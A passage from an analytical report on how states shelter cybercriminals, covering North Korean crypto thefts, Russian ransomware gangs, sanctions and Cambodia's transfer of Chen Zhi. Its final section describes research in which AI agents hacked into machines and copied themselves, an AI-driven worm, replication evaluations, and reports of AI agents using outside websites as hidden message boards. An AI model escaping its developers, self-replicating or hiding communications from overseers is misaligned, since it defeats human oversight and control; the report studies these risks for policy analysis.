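This time the authorities and the industry reacted much faster. The US Secret Service said it had worked with companies to freeze much of the money within minutes. Nearly $2.7 billion was in assets that somebody could block, mostly stablecoins, which are tokens tied to the value of a currency such as the dollar. Their issuers can disable them in a particular wallet. By November 23 the total frozen, seized or returned had passed $2.9 billion, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026).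 That is about 45 percent of the stolen money, compared with less than 4 percent after the Bybit theft.

Freezing coins only stops them from moving. To return them, the government usually has to seize them with a court's approval and then win a forfeiture case, which transfers ownership. The Justice Department (2026) announced on November 12 that it had court authority to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion, and eleven days later it began forfeiture proceedings for $1.1 billion. By early December, Binance had got back about $28 million, less than half a percent of its loss. The Korea Daily's *Binance hack recovery* (2026) calls this the first major recovery.

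The rest will be harder to freeze. TRM Labs estimated at the end of October that the attacker still held $2.4 billion in assets with no issuer that could freeze them. Three weeks later Elliptic found $2.35 billion in wallets linked to the theft, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). Elliptic had also traced $149 million in bitcoin to coinjoins, transactions that combine many people's coins to make it hard to tell whose went where.

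### How much North Korea steals

The FBI's statements are the best guide to who was responsible for individual thefts. The best annual totals come from the MSMT and the US government, but they stop at the end of 2025, so later figures have to come from private companies. In January 2026 the State Department added $400 million to the MSMT's figure, which put the 2025 total above $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). The tracing company Chainalysis estimated the total at $2.02 billion, 51 percent more than in 2024. TRM Labs estimated that North Korea stole $643 million in the first half of 2026, or 66 percent of all cryptocurrency stolen worldwide, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

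| Period | Amount stolen | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | At least $1.19 billion | MSMT |
| 2024 | About $1.34 billion | Chainalysis (implied by its 51 percent increase) |
| January to September 2025 | At least $1.65 billion | MSMT |
| 2025 | More than $2 billion | State Department, via Global Sanctions |
| 2025 | $2.02 billion | Chainalysis |
| January to June 2026 | $643 million | TRM Labs, via RYT9 |
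| January to October 30, 2026 | $7.4 billion | TRM Labs |

The 2024 figures differ at least partly because the MSMT counts only thefts it can attribute to North Korea with a high degree of certainty. It says the true total may be higher. The dollar value of stolen coins also depends on when they are valued, and victims sometimes revise their losses. After a theft from the exchange Bitget in September 2026, Reddy (2026), in *North Korean cybercriminals linked to $352M heist from crypto exchange Bitget*, gave the loss as $351.6 million, while Greig later put it above $387 million. Bitget itself blamed North Korea for the theft.

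Small thefts are easy to miss. The Justice Department says that a campaign called FaceStealer, which deceived people through video-conferencing platforms, took more than $400 million in about 18 months. TRM's total for the first half of 2026 includes almost $580 million from two April thefts, from the platforms Drift and KelpDAO, and only about $60 million from everything else. The total therefore probably omits some of FaceStealer's victims, unless most of the campaign's losses fell outside those six months or one of the two April thefts was part of it.

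The close agreement between the State Department's and Chainalysis's figures for 2025 is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent counts would be, because Chainalysis contributed to the MSMT report that the department was building on.

A few large thefts also dominate the totals. Without the Bybit theft, Chainalysis's figure for 2025 would be around $600 million, less than half its figure for 2024. So the 51 percent increase reflects that one theft, not a generally busier year. TRM Labs attributes $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion stolen since 2017 to five thefts.

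### Ransomware for the hospitals, servers for the spies

Andariel used ransomware to pay for espionage. In July 2024 American prosecutors announced the indictment of one of its hackers, Rim Jong Hyok. According to the MSMT, he and others extorted five American hospitals and medical providers in 2021 and 2022. The attacks locked staff out of patient records and other systems, and some providers had to cancel appointments. A Kansas hospital paid about $100,000.

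According to the prosecutors, the hackers used ransoms to buy servers, which they then used to attack targets such as NASA and American air force bases. They took more than 30 gigabytes of data from a defense contractor. People in Hong Kong helped the hackers convert at least one ransom into Chinese yuan, and somebody withdrew the money from a cash machine in Dandong, on the Chinese side of the bridge to North Korea.

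Evil Corp allegedly did the reverse, using break-ins it had made for money to collect documents for the FSB. But Evil Corp kept its ransoms, while Andariel used its ransoms to pay for more of the state's own work. An agency that can finance itself this way needs less from the government's budget, which may help explain why a spying unit attacked hospitals.

North Korean hackers have also worked with criminal gangs. In October 2024, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks reported that Andariel had broken into a network where somebody later deployed Play, a criminal gang's ransomware. They could not tell whether Andariel had joined the gang as an affiliate or had only sold it access. In March 2025, Microsoft said that a group it calls Moonstone Sleet had begun using ransomware from Qilin, the gang whose affiliate accused it of withholding ransoms. The MSMT couldn't confirm Moonstone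 Sleet's place in the North Korean state.

Renting ransomware gives these hackers the same advantages that LockBit gave Evil Corp. It also creates a problem for Russia, which tolerates such gangs. If Qilin shares ransoms with North Korean hackers, the gang is helping a government under UN sanctions that Russia voted for.

### Remote jobs under false names

North Korean programmers also take remote jobs with foreign companies under false or stolen identities. The employer typically mails a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper keeps it switched on and connected. The worker controls it from China or elsewhere, so he appears to the company to be working in the United States. Some helpers look after many such laptops, in what investigators call laptop farms. Helpers may also receive the worker's salary and pass it on.

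The MSMT found teams of these workers in at least eight countries. Between 1,000 and 1,500 people were in China, by far the largest group, and others were in Russia, Laos, Cambodia and four African countries. Some never leave North Korea. CSIS's *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker* puts the workers' earnings at an estimated $350 million to $800 million a year as of 2024.

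That estimate is hard to reconcile with the others. Even if all 1,500 workers in China earned $10,000 a month, near the top of the range, they would bring in only $180 million a year. So either many more people are working inside North Korea and in other countries, or the estimate is too high. MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) gives nearly the same amount, $450 million to $800 million in 2025, for the whole overseas labor program, which may have more than 100,000 workers.

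The government takes 80 to 90 percent of those workers' pay, and sometimes more than they earned, leaving them in debt to the state. Officials also control whom they can talk to and where they can go. Russian hackers drive cars, go to cafés and argue over unpaid shares, and foreign police can offer a reward to anyone willing to betray them. It would probably be much harder to get such an offer to a worker in a supervised dormitory in Shenyang.

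Some of the programmers also steal from their employers. The US Justice Department charged four North Koreans who had allegedly posed as remote workers with stealing nearly $1 million in cryptocurrency. The MSMT concludes that IT workers and the hacking units increasingly share methods and goals.

Police can arrest the helpers. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced that four Americans and a Ukrainian who had supplied identities had pleaded guilty. In October 2026 the FBI announced charges against 14 people, two arrests and operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas. Agents seized about 187 devices, and the schemes affected more than 70 American companies (Justice Department, 2026).

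### Other countries' banks, brokers and dormitories

North Korea can protect its hackers from arrest at home, but it depends on people in other countries to turn billions in stolen cryptocurrency into usable money. The MSMT names helpers in Russia, Argentina, Cambodia, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, but China is the most important. North Korea used at least fifteen Chinese banks to launder its earnings and relied heavily on Chinese brokers who exchange cryptocurrency for cash outside the regular exchanges. The Justice Department's *United States Files Complaint to Forfeit 280 Cryptocurrency Accounts* described such brokers as early as 2020.

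TraderTraitor seems to sell its stolen coins very quickly. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that the group sells them to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the loss if somebody freezes the coins. People watching the blockchain may think they are following North Korea when they are "actually just watching Chinese launderers at work". If he is right, some of the $2.4 billion that TRM Labs says the Binance attacker still holds may already belong to someone else.

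China can hardly claim ignorance. Some MSMT governments gave it most of the team's information about China in 2024, including names. If that information was accurate and China did nothing, it tolerated these people as much as Russia tolerates its gangs, except that they work for another state. China may have acted on some of the names without announcing it. It also sent home 10,000 to 20,000 North Korean laborers between 2023 and 2025, though about 10,000 new ones arrived between January 2025 and January 2026, according to the MSMT.

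Russia plays a more active part. According to the MSMT, Russia had 15,000 to 30,000 North Korean laborers at the end of 2025, and its government created a student visa scheme to disguise them. Some build military drones at a factory in Tatarstan. In 2025 North Korea was planning to send 40,000 more laborers to Russia, including several teams of IT workers. UN resolutions required every country to send North Korean workers home by the end of 2019.

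### The end of the UN panel

For 15 years, a panel of independent experts investigated breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea for the Security Council. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, and the panel disbanded the next month. CYFIRMA's *NORTH KOREAN CYBER CRIME AS A STATECRAFT TOOL* (2025) traces the breakdown to May 2022, when Russia and China vetoed new sanctions after a North Korean missile test. The Council had last added sanctions in 2017.

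The veto ended the panel of investigators but left the sanctions in force, since repealing them would take a new resolution that the United States, Britain or France could veto. Russia had argued that the sanctions should have an end date. It also had a more practical reason to want the panel gone, because the panel would have kept reporting on the weapons Russia was getting from North Korea for its war in Ukraine.

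Eleven governments set up the MSMT in October 2024 to continue the panel's work. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, according to the UK government. It published a report on hacking in October 2025 and one on labor in September 2026.

An important weakness of the MSMT is that Russia and China can dismiss its conclusions as Western accusations more easily than they could the panel's. Russian and Chinese experts sat on the panel, while the MSMT consists of the United States and its partners, and much of what it publishes is their own intelligence. But Russia and China can't delay or weaken its reports. Before publishing its labor report, the team contacted 35 countries and included the responses that offered substantial new information, but it can't make any of those countries act.

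### Sanctions on a state that is already cut off

A sanctions designation works by cutting the target off from money or business it still has. North Korea had lost most of its legal access to foreign trade and banking by the end of 2017, so adding another hacker or front company to a list takes away very little. In late October 2026, eleven countries and the European Union issued a joint statement backing the existing sanctions and welcoming new American, Australian and EU ones. North Korea replied that pressure would not work, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). A sanctioned government would be expected to say that, but the Binance theft took place in the same week.

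Sanctions are also less effective against theft than against ransomware. They hurt Evil Corp by making its victims afraid to pay, but North Korea didn't need anyone at Bybit or Binance to agree to a payment.

Sanctions may even have encouraged the hacking. CSIS argues that North Korea turned increasingly to IT workers as sanctions reduced its other sources of foreign currency. A government in that position would have little more to lose by sheltering an unauthorized AI copy that earned it money.

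However, North Korea isn't completely isolated. It sells labor to China and Russia, and its banned coal exports have recovered through a shipping network that runs through both countries, according to a rights group cited in AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026). So North Korea still has a good deal to lose, but mainly in business with two governments that have chosen not to cut it off. This explains why the sanctions are weak better than isolation does. It also suggests that pressure on Chinese banks and brokers would do more than adding another name in Pyongyang to the sanctions list, although Western governments would have to risk a quarrel with China.

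Supporters of sanctions can reply that sanctions were never likely to make Kim give up hacking, but are worth having if they make it less profitable. Barnhart's account of the laundering supports this argument. Launderers who lose money to freezes should offer less for the next batch of stolen coins, so North Korea would eventually bear part of the loss even if it had already sold the frozen coins. The increase in the frozen share from under 4 percent to about 45 percent is the best evidence that this loss can be large.

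But sanctions explain only part of that increase. Companies can freeze stolen coins, and courts can order their forfeiture, whether or not the thief is on a sanctions list. Much of the success also depended on which coins the hackers took and how quickly the companies reacted. After Binance, the FBI saw the hackers converting what they could into ether, which has no issuer to block it. They will probably try to convert their coins sooner next time.

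Even the unusually successful response to the Binance theft left more than $3 billion beyond the authorities' reach, over twice the amount stolen from Bybit. The authorities would have had to freeze nearly four fifths of the Binance money to limit North Korea to what it took from Bybit. How much of the remaining money reaches the North Korean government depends on the launderers' commission. If that commission has risen sharply since 2025, sanctions and seizures are costing North Korea more than the totals for stolen coins suggest, but no public source tracks the commission.

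## What sanctions, talks and police operations achieved

A foreign government that wants to stop sheltered hackers can try to persuade the host state to withdraw its protection, or to make the crime less profitable while the protection lasts. These aims should be judged separately, because a measure can fail at one and succeed at the other. In the five cases, Russia made some arrests under pressure but went on tolerating other hackers, and North Korea changed nothing. Efforts to reduce profits had better results, at least against ransomware.

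| Case | Service to the state | Harm at home | Pressure | Host's response | Effect on the criminals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil Corp | Alleged espionage | None known | US sanctions and charges in 2019, more sanctions in 2024 | None visible | Lower income, repeated changes of name |
| REvil | None known | None known | Talks between presidents, American hacking, arrests abroad | 14 detentions, 8 convictions for card fraud and malware | Gang closed before the Russian arrests |
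| Conti and Trickbot | Stolen documents | None known | Server seizures, sanctions, German warrants | A few short detentions | Conti broke up after a leak, leaders still free |
| Cryptex and Aeza | None known for Cryptex, propaganda hosting by Aeza | Drug sales through a market that Aeza hosted | Seizures and sanctions, which for Aeza came after the arrests | Nearly 100 arrests at Cryptex, founders arrested at Aeza | Cryptex lost its servers and its leader, Aeza kept running |
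| North Korea | The hackers are state employees | None known | Sanctions, asset freezes, arrests of helpers abroad | None | Record thefts, but a larger share frozen |

It is hard to credit any one measure with these results, because REvil faced several at once and no government is known to have arranged the leak that broke up Conti.

### Arrests without a change of policy

The talks after Geneva and the operation against Cryptex did the most to change Russia's conduct, since Russian police acted soon afterwards against people the Americans had named. But Russia also arrests hackers for its own reasons. Recorded Future lists eight Russian police actions from July 2024 to June 2025 and directly connects only two of them with Operation Endgame. The other six include the arrests of Mikhail Matveev, whom American prosecutors had charged with ransomware attacks, and of people behind Mamont, a program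 that stole from Russian bank customers. Foreign officials could easily take credit for an arrest that Russia would have made anyway.

None of the five cases clearly shows sanctions alone leading to an arrest. Evil Corp's leaders stayed free. The sanctions on Cryptex came with an indictment and the seizure of its servers, so they may have added little.

### What ransomware earns

Chainalysis estimates yearly ransom payments by adding up transfers to cryptocurrency addresses that it can link to gangs. It keeps finding more such addresses, so its first estimate for a year tends to be too low.

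| Year | Ransom payments | Share of victims who paid |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | 72.2% |
| 2024 | $892 million (first estimate $813 million) | 63.8% |
| 2025 | $820 million (first estimate) | 28.8% |

The 2023 total comes from Recorded Future, and the later totals come from The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. The shares come from Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*, which gives 78.9 percent for 2022.

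Ransomware payments clearly dropped in 2024, when police seized LockBit's systems and another large gang, ALPHV, shut down and kept its affiliates' money. They then stayed roughly level in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* describes 2025 as the second straight year of decline, but the 8 percent fall compares a first estimate for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. The first estimates for the two years are almost the same, and Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million, which would put it slightly above 2024.

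There is no comparable total for 2026 yet. The best recent figures come from Coveware, a company that helps victims respond to ransomware, and cover only its own cases. *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (Coveware, 2026) reports that payment rates rose slightly in the third quarter but stayed near historic lows, with no ransom paid in nearly 80 percent of incidents. The average payment fell 45 percent from the previous quarter to about $1.03 million, while the median rose 167 percent to $400,000. One or two very large ransoms can change the average a lot, so these figures are a weak guide to the year's total.

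### Why attacks rise when payments don't

Comparitech, a website that tracks the gangs' claims, counted 2,627 attacks from July to September 2026, the most it had recorded in any quarter. That was 61 percent more than a year earlier (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). *Ransomware Attacks Rise as Rival Gangs Vie For Market Supremacy* (Palmer, 2026) reports another count of almost 3,000 for the same months.

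Victims had confirmed only 247 of the 2,627 attacks Comparitech counted. Many of the others are probably real, because companies have good reasons not to disclose attacks, but gangs also invent victims or copy them from each other, as Babuk 2.0 did. The trend is more reliable than the totals, as long as the share of false claims hasn't changed much.

Total payments can stay level while attacks rise if fewer victims pay but the payments are larger. Chainalysis found that claimed attacks rose 50 percent in 2025 while the share of victims paying fell by more than half, which implies that about a third fewer victims paid. But the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,565.

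The share of victims who paid fell from 63.8 to 28.8 percent in one year, a drop steep enough to raise doubts. If Chainalysis counted victims using the gangs' claims, a rise in false claims would have lowered the share even if real victims paid as often as before. Coveware's rate, which comes from cases the company handled, doesn't have this problem and is also low.

Victims have learned that paying for silence often fails. The South African technology company MIP Holdings paid a gang called The Gentlemen to delete stolen data, and the gang later began listing MIP's clients on its website to extort them too. Leaked chats from another gang, Silent Ransom Group, exposed several victims that had paid to keep their break-ins secret. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25 percent of victims paid after the Clop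 gang stole data through Accellion's file-transfer software in 2021, and argues that such campaigns have since become less effective.

Refusing to pay a ransom can also harm the victim. The Swiss train maker Stadler Rail rejected a $12.3 million demand in July 2026, and the state of Berlin refused to pay $2.3 million. In both cases the gang published the stolen data.

Meanwhile, attacks have become cheaper and easier to carry out. Criminals who sell access to companies' networks charged about $1,400 on average in 2023 and $439 in 2026, according to figures that The Record cites. Leaked code lets newcomers produce ransomware with little skill. Recorded Future found 236 new variants in the first nine months of 2025, most of them based on existing programs. AI may also be making attacks easier. In July 2026, researchers identified JadePuffer, believed to be the first ransomware attack carried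 out entirely by AI.

Lower payment rates may lead to more attacks, because when fewer victims pay, a gang has to attack more of them to earn the same amount. A measure that reduces gangs' income per attack could therefore leave more companies with stolen data and broken systems. Ransom totals also leave out most of the damage. The 2025 attack on Jaguar Land Rover caused more than $2.5 billion in economic losses, about three times the ransom payments Chainalysis had found for the whole year.

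### How much governments contributed

Some of the gangs' trouble comes from legal pressure on victims. In August 2024 a gang called Hunters International announced that it would stop encrypting victims' data and only steal it. It said payments had fallen sharply, mainly because of publicity, and that it could not earn money unless the authorities authorized a payment. The gang was promoting a new business model, so it had a reason to exaggerate the problems with the old one, but its complaint fits what happened to Evil Corp after the 2019 sanctions. Chainalysis also attributes the fall in payments to companies' better response to attacks, which might have improved without sanctions.

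Police operations have done lasting damage to at least one large gang, LockBit, without reducing the number of attacks. Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025* ranks LockBit 35th, down from first. Qilin took first place and listed more than 40 victims in every month of the year except January.

Breaking up the large gangs may still have helped. According to *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026), the security company Check Point found that the ten leading gangs accounted for less than half of the activity it observed in the third quarter of 2026, a record low. Chainalysis says that many of the smaller groups use poorly designed malware, whose effects victims can sometimes undo without paying. If Chainalysis is right, police made the trade less efficient even though more gangs joined it.

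Suppliers can recover quickly. In May 2025 police took down the infrastructure of Lumma, an infostealer. Forum users claimed that its makers kept selling it privately, and by the end of August the makers were advertising again. When Russia arrested Aeza's founders, customers complained about downtime and suspended payments. Aeza lost some of its customers' trust because of the arrests, but those customers could move to rival hosts, which offered them "refugee services".

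Megan Stifel, who runs the Ransomware Task Force, a group of experts from government and industry, told Congress in April 2026 that the national security threat from ransomware had decreased over five years (Stifel (2026), in *Testimony of Megan Stifel Online Scams Crypto Fraud and Digital Extortion*). Her organization's progress chart, in the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Ransomware Task Force at 5 Years* (2026), shows significant action on 24 of the group's 48 recommendations and none on four. Stifel was partly judging her own group's work. Her claim could be true even if attacks are rising, as long as fewer of them hit essential services. But claimed attacks on healthcare rose 39 percent from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, and those on utilities 32 percent.

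Virtual Routes' *The long road to holding ransomware criminals accountable* (2026) adds 20 government measures taken between July and September to its list of actions against ransomware. Attacks reached a record in the same three months. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the measures, so the record doesn't show that they had no effect.

### Spies and criminals on the same lists

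The 2019 sanctions on Evil Corp named the hackers but not Benderskiy, their alleged protector. On July 13, 2026, the European Union and Britain sanctioned intelligence officers alongside criminals and companies. It was their first time adopting cyber sanctions in parallel. *Exposing Russia's malicious cyber ecosystem* (2026), by the EU's diplomatic service, describes the EU's part as the bloc's largest cyber package so far.

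Britain sanctioned 24 people and companies and the EU sanctioned 13, according to ComplexDiscovery's *UK and EU impose first simultaneous cyber sanctions*. Ten of those on the British list were people connected with Rybar, a media company that spreads pro-Kremlin stories, and they were sanctioned under separate rules. The list also included three senior GRU officers and the company IMPULS. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* alleges that IMPULS worked with a GRU unit to recruit hackers from Russian universities.

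Britain also sanctioned people behind Lumma, which had at least 2,100 victims in the country in the previous six months. It said Russia had spied using passwords stolen with Lumma, but it did not explain how Russia had obtained them. Lumma's makers need not have worked for the state, since criminals sell stolen passwords to many buyers.

On the same day, the United States sanctioned suppliers of malware and servers to ransomware gangs (US Treasury, *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* (2026)). In November the EU added NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group accused of flooding websites with traffic, to its cyber sanctions list. It also sanctioned the firm behind the Doppelganger propaganda campaign and 24 of its employees (Martin, *EU sanctions pro-Russia hackers, two dozen staff at Kremlin disinformation contractor* (2026)).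 Britain had already sanctioned 22 of those employees.

Russia's conduct has not visibly changed since July, though five months is a short time. GRU officers probably have little property in Europe to lose. The British government said that Russian intelligence services had been giving criminals tasks to support the war in Ukraine. If so, the state has grown closer to these criminals despite years of sanctions.

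Joint sanctions may be more useful against companies. Aeza used its Serbian and British companies for months before the United States sanctioned them. If several governments sanction a network's known companies on the same day, its owners have fewer places to move it, though they can still set up new companies.

### The Counter Ransomware Initiative

The United States launched the Counter Ransomware Initiative, an international group, in 2021 with just over 30 members, according to *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the 5th International Counter Ransomware Initiative* (Teo, 2025). It had 76 member countries and organizations when it held its sixth summit in Singapore on October 16, 2026. *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?* (Pérez-Alonso, 2026) reports that, unlike at earlier summits, the members published no joint statement, and the steering committee published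 no summary.

Singapore International Cyber Week's *Counter Ransomware Initiative (CRI) Summit 2026* describes the summit as invitation-only. The members may have disagreed or preferred to keep their work private. A year earlier, they had at least endorsed advice on protecting supply chains, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Hosted the 5th Counter Ransomware Initiative Summit* (2025).

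Russia is not a member, so the group can't use its meetings to negotiate with the most important host state. It can make ransomware less profitable by helping members share information, trace payments and resist demands. New members would help most if they were countries where gangs launder money or rent servers.

### Proposals to name state sponsors

Some American legislators have wanted to punish the host states themselves. In August 2021 Senators Marco Rubio and Dianne Feinstein proposed that the State Department and intelligence agencies designate countries that supported ransomware schemes as "state sponsors of ransomware", according to The Watch (2021). Which countries qualified would depend largely on whether a government that merely ignored a gang counted as supporting it.

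The Senate Intelligence Committee returned to the idea of designating state sponsors of ransomware in a 2024 bill, which also named gangs, including Conti, LockBit and REvil, as hostile foreign cyber actors. Computer Weekly compared the proposed penalties to those for state sponsors of terrorism, which include bans on American aid and arms sales, export controls and financial restrictions. The United States does not appear to have designated any country since then.

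A newer bill, US Congress' *Cyber Deterrence and Response Act of 2025* (2025), would instead have the president designate foreign people and organizations as "critical cyber threat actors" and sanction them. Federal agencies would also have to agree on a common method for deciding who was behind an attack, according to Nextgov's *New bill proposes government-wide processes to attribute, sanction hackers* (2025). BillTrack50 (2025) shows that the bill went to committee on November 25, 2025, and records no further progress.

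A state-sponsor label would put pressure on the government that protects the hackers. But Russia was already under heavy sanctions over Ukraine when the Senate committee made its proposal, and it gets no American arms or aid that Washington could cut off. The label would be a stronger threat to a country that still traded freely with the United States and had only begun to tolerate a gang. Congress would also have to give such a country a way off the list, or its government would gain nothing by making arrests.

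### Hackers in prisoner exchanges

Russia has used prisoner exchanges to get convicted computer criminals back. In August 2024 the United States released Vladislav Klyushin and Roman Seleznev in a large exchange that freed the American journalist Evan Gershkovich. Klyushin was serving nine years for a scheme that used stolen corporate information to make $93 million on the stock market. Seleznev had dealt in stolen payment cards. In February 2025 the United States returned Alexander Vinnik, who had admitted laundering billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, in exchange for the American teacher Marc Fogel.

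Recorded Future thinks Russia wanted Klyushin and Seleznev back because of their connections. Klyushin's company had contracts with the Kremlin, and one of his codefendants was a GRU officer involved in hacking the Democratic National Committee in 2016. Seleznev's father was a member of parliament. Vinnik had no comparable connection that is publicly known, but his treatment shows that Russia can use a criminal case to protect a suspect. The interior ministry had opened its own case against him to keep him from being sent to the United States, and the authorities dropped it after the exchange.

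The prisoner swap that freed Vinnik is the best evidence that cybercriminals have bargaining value. The 2024 swap is weaker evidence because it involved many prisoners, including Vadim Krasikov, an assassin whose return Putin had openly sought. Klyushin and Seleznev may have been minor additions to a deal that Russia wanted mainly for Krasikov.

Recorded Future argues that prisoner exchanges weaken deterrence for well-connected hackers, who can hope that Moscow will get them out. The effect is probably limited. Before they were exchanged, Seleznev had spent about ten years in custody, Vinnik more than seven and Klyushin more than three. Most hackers have less reason to expect help, especially Ukrainians such as Vasinskyi, the REvil affiliate who received 13 years. Recorded Future also quotes a forum user who wrote that the risk of decades in prison made legal work more attractive, although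 others replied that crime still paid better in poor countries.

Prisoner exchanges also give Russia a reason to hold more foreigners, because it can trade them later. But the United States may gain more by trading a captured hacker than by keeping him in prison for the rest of his sentence to deter others.

### Cambodia and Chen Zhi

Russia and North Korea are poor guides to how other states respond to pressure, because both are on bad terms with the governments making most of the demands. Cambodia offers a contrast. Criminal groups there have run compounds where workers, many held by force, cheat people around the world through fake investments and romances. In October 2025 American prosecutors charged Chen Zhi, the Chinese-born chairman of the Cambodian conglomerate Prince Group, with directing such compounds. The United States and Britain sanctioned him, and the United States also sought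 to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin. Prince Group denied the accusations.

In January 2026 Cambodia reportedly arrested Chen and sent him to China at Beijing's request. He had advised Cambodian prime ministers, so he seemed to have the kind of connections that protected Evil Corp's leaders. If the reports are right, those connections did not protect him once China asked for him.

China is the region's most powerful country and one of Cambodia's main sources of investment, though the two don't share a border. Chinese people were among both those cheated and those working in the compounds, so China had a reason to demand action, and it could penalize Cambodia for refusing. The United States also had many victims but less influence over Cambodia's government. By the same reasoning, a host state might give up an unauthorized AI copy more readily if the copy stole from people in a country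 the host depended on.

The American measures may also have mattered, since they came only three months before the transfer and made Chen a liability. Sending him to China also benefited anyone in Cambodia who had protected him, because he would not be able to testify in an American court. Giving up one prominent man does not close the compounds. If they continued under other owners, the transfer would look more like Russia's arrest of Aeza's founders than an end to tolerance.

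Russia's gangs have made a similar demand from a powerful friend less likely by telling affiliates not to attack the BRICS countries, but not all of them comply. India had 100 victims listed on extortion sites in 2024, the most in Asia, and Comparitech's count of claimed attacks there more than doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. India is also a major buyer of Russian oil, which gives it more influence in Moscow than Washington has. If Russia arrested a well-connected gang leader at India's request, and the United States had not charged that person, the arrest would be much better evidence for the explanation than Chen's transfer, because an American indictment could not have prompted it.

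## How an AI copy differs from a hacker as a guest of the state

Cambodia could satisfy China by handing over Chen Zhi because he couldn't be copied. If a government gave up an unauthorized AI copy, others might still be running abroad, and the government could secretly keep one for itself. How much this matters depends on what AI systems can already do, and researchers tested this several times in 2026.

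### Copying in a test

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) appears to be the first demonstration of an AI model breaking into a machine and installing a complete working copy of itself there. The researchers told an AI agent to get into a second computer and set up a model on it, then left it alone. The second computer ran a simple website with one weakness they had planted, and had nothing to detect or slow an attacker. A run counted as a success if the newly installed model answered a request.

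Several of the agents used versions of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, which means that anyone can download its weights.

| Agent | Weights it copied | Success, leaving out refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own | 19% (9 of 47) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Its own | 13% (4 of 31) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 33% (16 of 48) | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 6% (2 of 36) | 6% |
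| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 81% (29 of 36) | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0% (0 of 47) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 33% (12 of 36) | 15% |

The scores measure ability better when they leave out refusals, but counting refusals shows how often the instructions produced a copy. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so their task was to install the largest Qwen model instead. Their scores therefore don't show that they could have escaped from their developers.

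In a separate run, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, the new copy copied itself to one in Finland, and that copy reached one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers stopped it there.

Outside a test, an agent would first have to find machines with suitable chips that it could break into. Air and colleagues think this is probably the main obstacle. In their test, they gave the agents the target's address and stored login details where real websites rarely keep them.

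A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by copying itself. The researchers released it 15 times, for a week each time, on an isolated network of 33 machines with common weaknesses. On average it took control of about 23 machines and copied itself to about 20. The worm needed only one open-weight model, small enough to run on a single graphics chip. Machines without such a chip ran the surrounding program and sent prompts to machines that had one, so not every copy of the worm included its own copy of the model. The researchers also left out features that would have helped the worm hide, so the test can't show how long it would have escaped notice.

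Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tests the skills a model would need to replicate. A model that fails some of these tests probably can't replicate on its own, but passing them all wouldn't prove that it could. AISI's results from the third quarter of 2025 showed several of the skills improving, though only in controlled, simplified settings. Air and colleagues cite the institute's figures as showing a rise from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025. AISI had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

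In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, described "rogue replication" as a separate kind of threat. It was concerned about agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown, which is more than any of these tests measured. Answering one request in a laboratory doesn't show that a model can pay next month's server bill or move when somebody finds it. Meanwhile, AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has removed it from the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI no longer makes releases depend on it.

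### Near cases outside the laboratory

No AI copy is known to have escaped and kept running where nobody could stop it. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, still considered such a full escape hypothetical in October. He distinguishes it from AI agents breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of restricted environments, both of which have already happened.

Some recent cases come close. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text-sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers found OpenAI agents had reached at least 12 more outside websites and used some as hidden message boards. But an agent can leave messages on a website while its weights stay on its developer's servers. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in October a malicious agent was searching the internet for exposed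 AI models and hijacking them to mine cryptocurrency. Someone with no right to use those models was using them, though their owners could presumably still switch them off.

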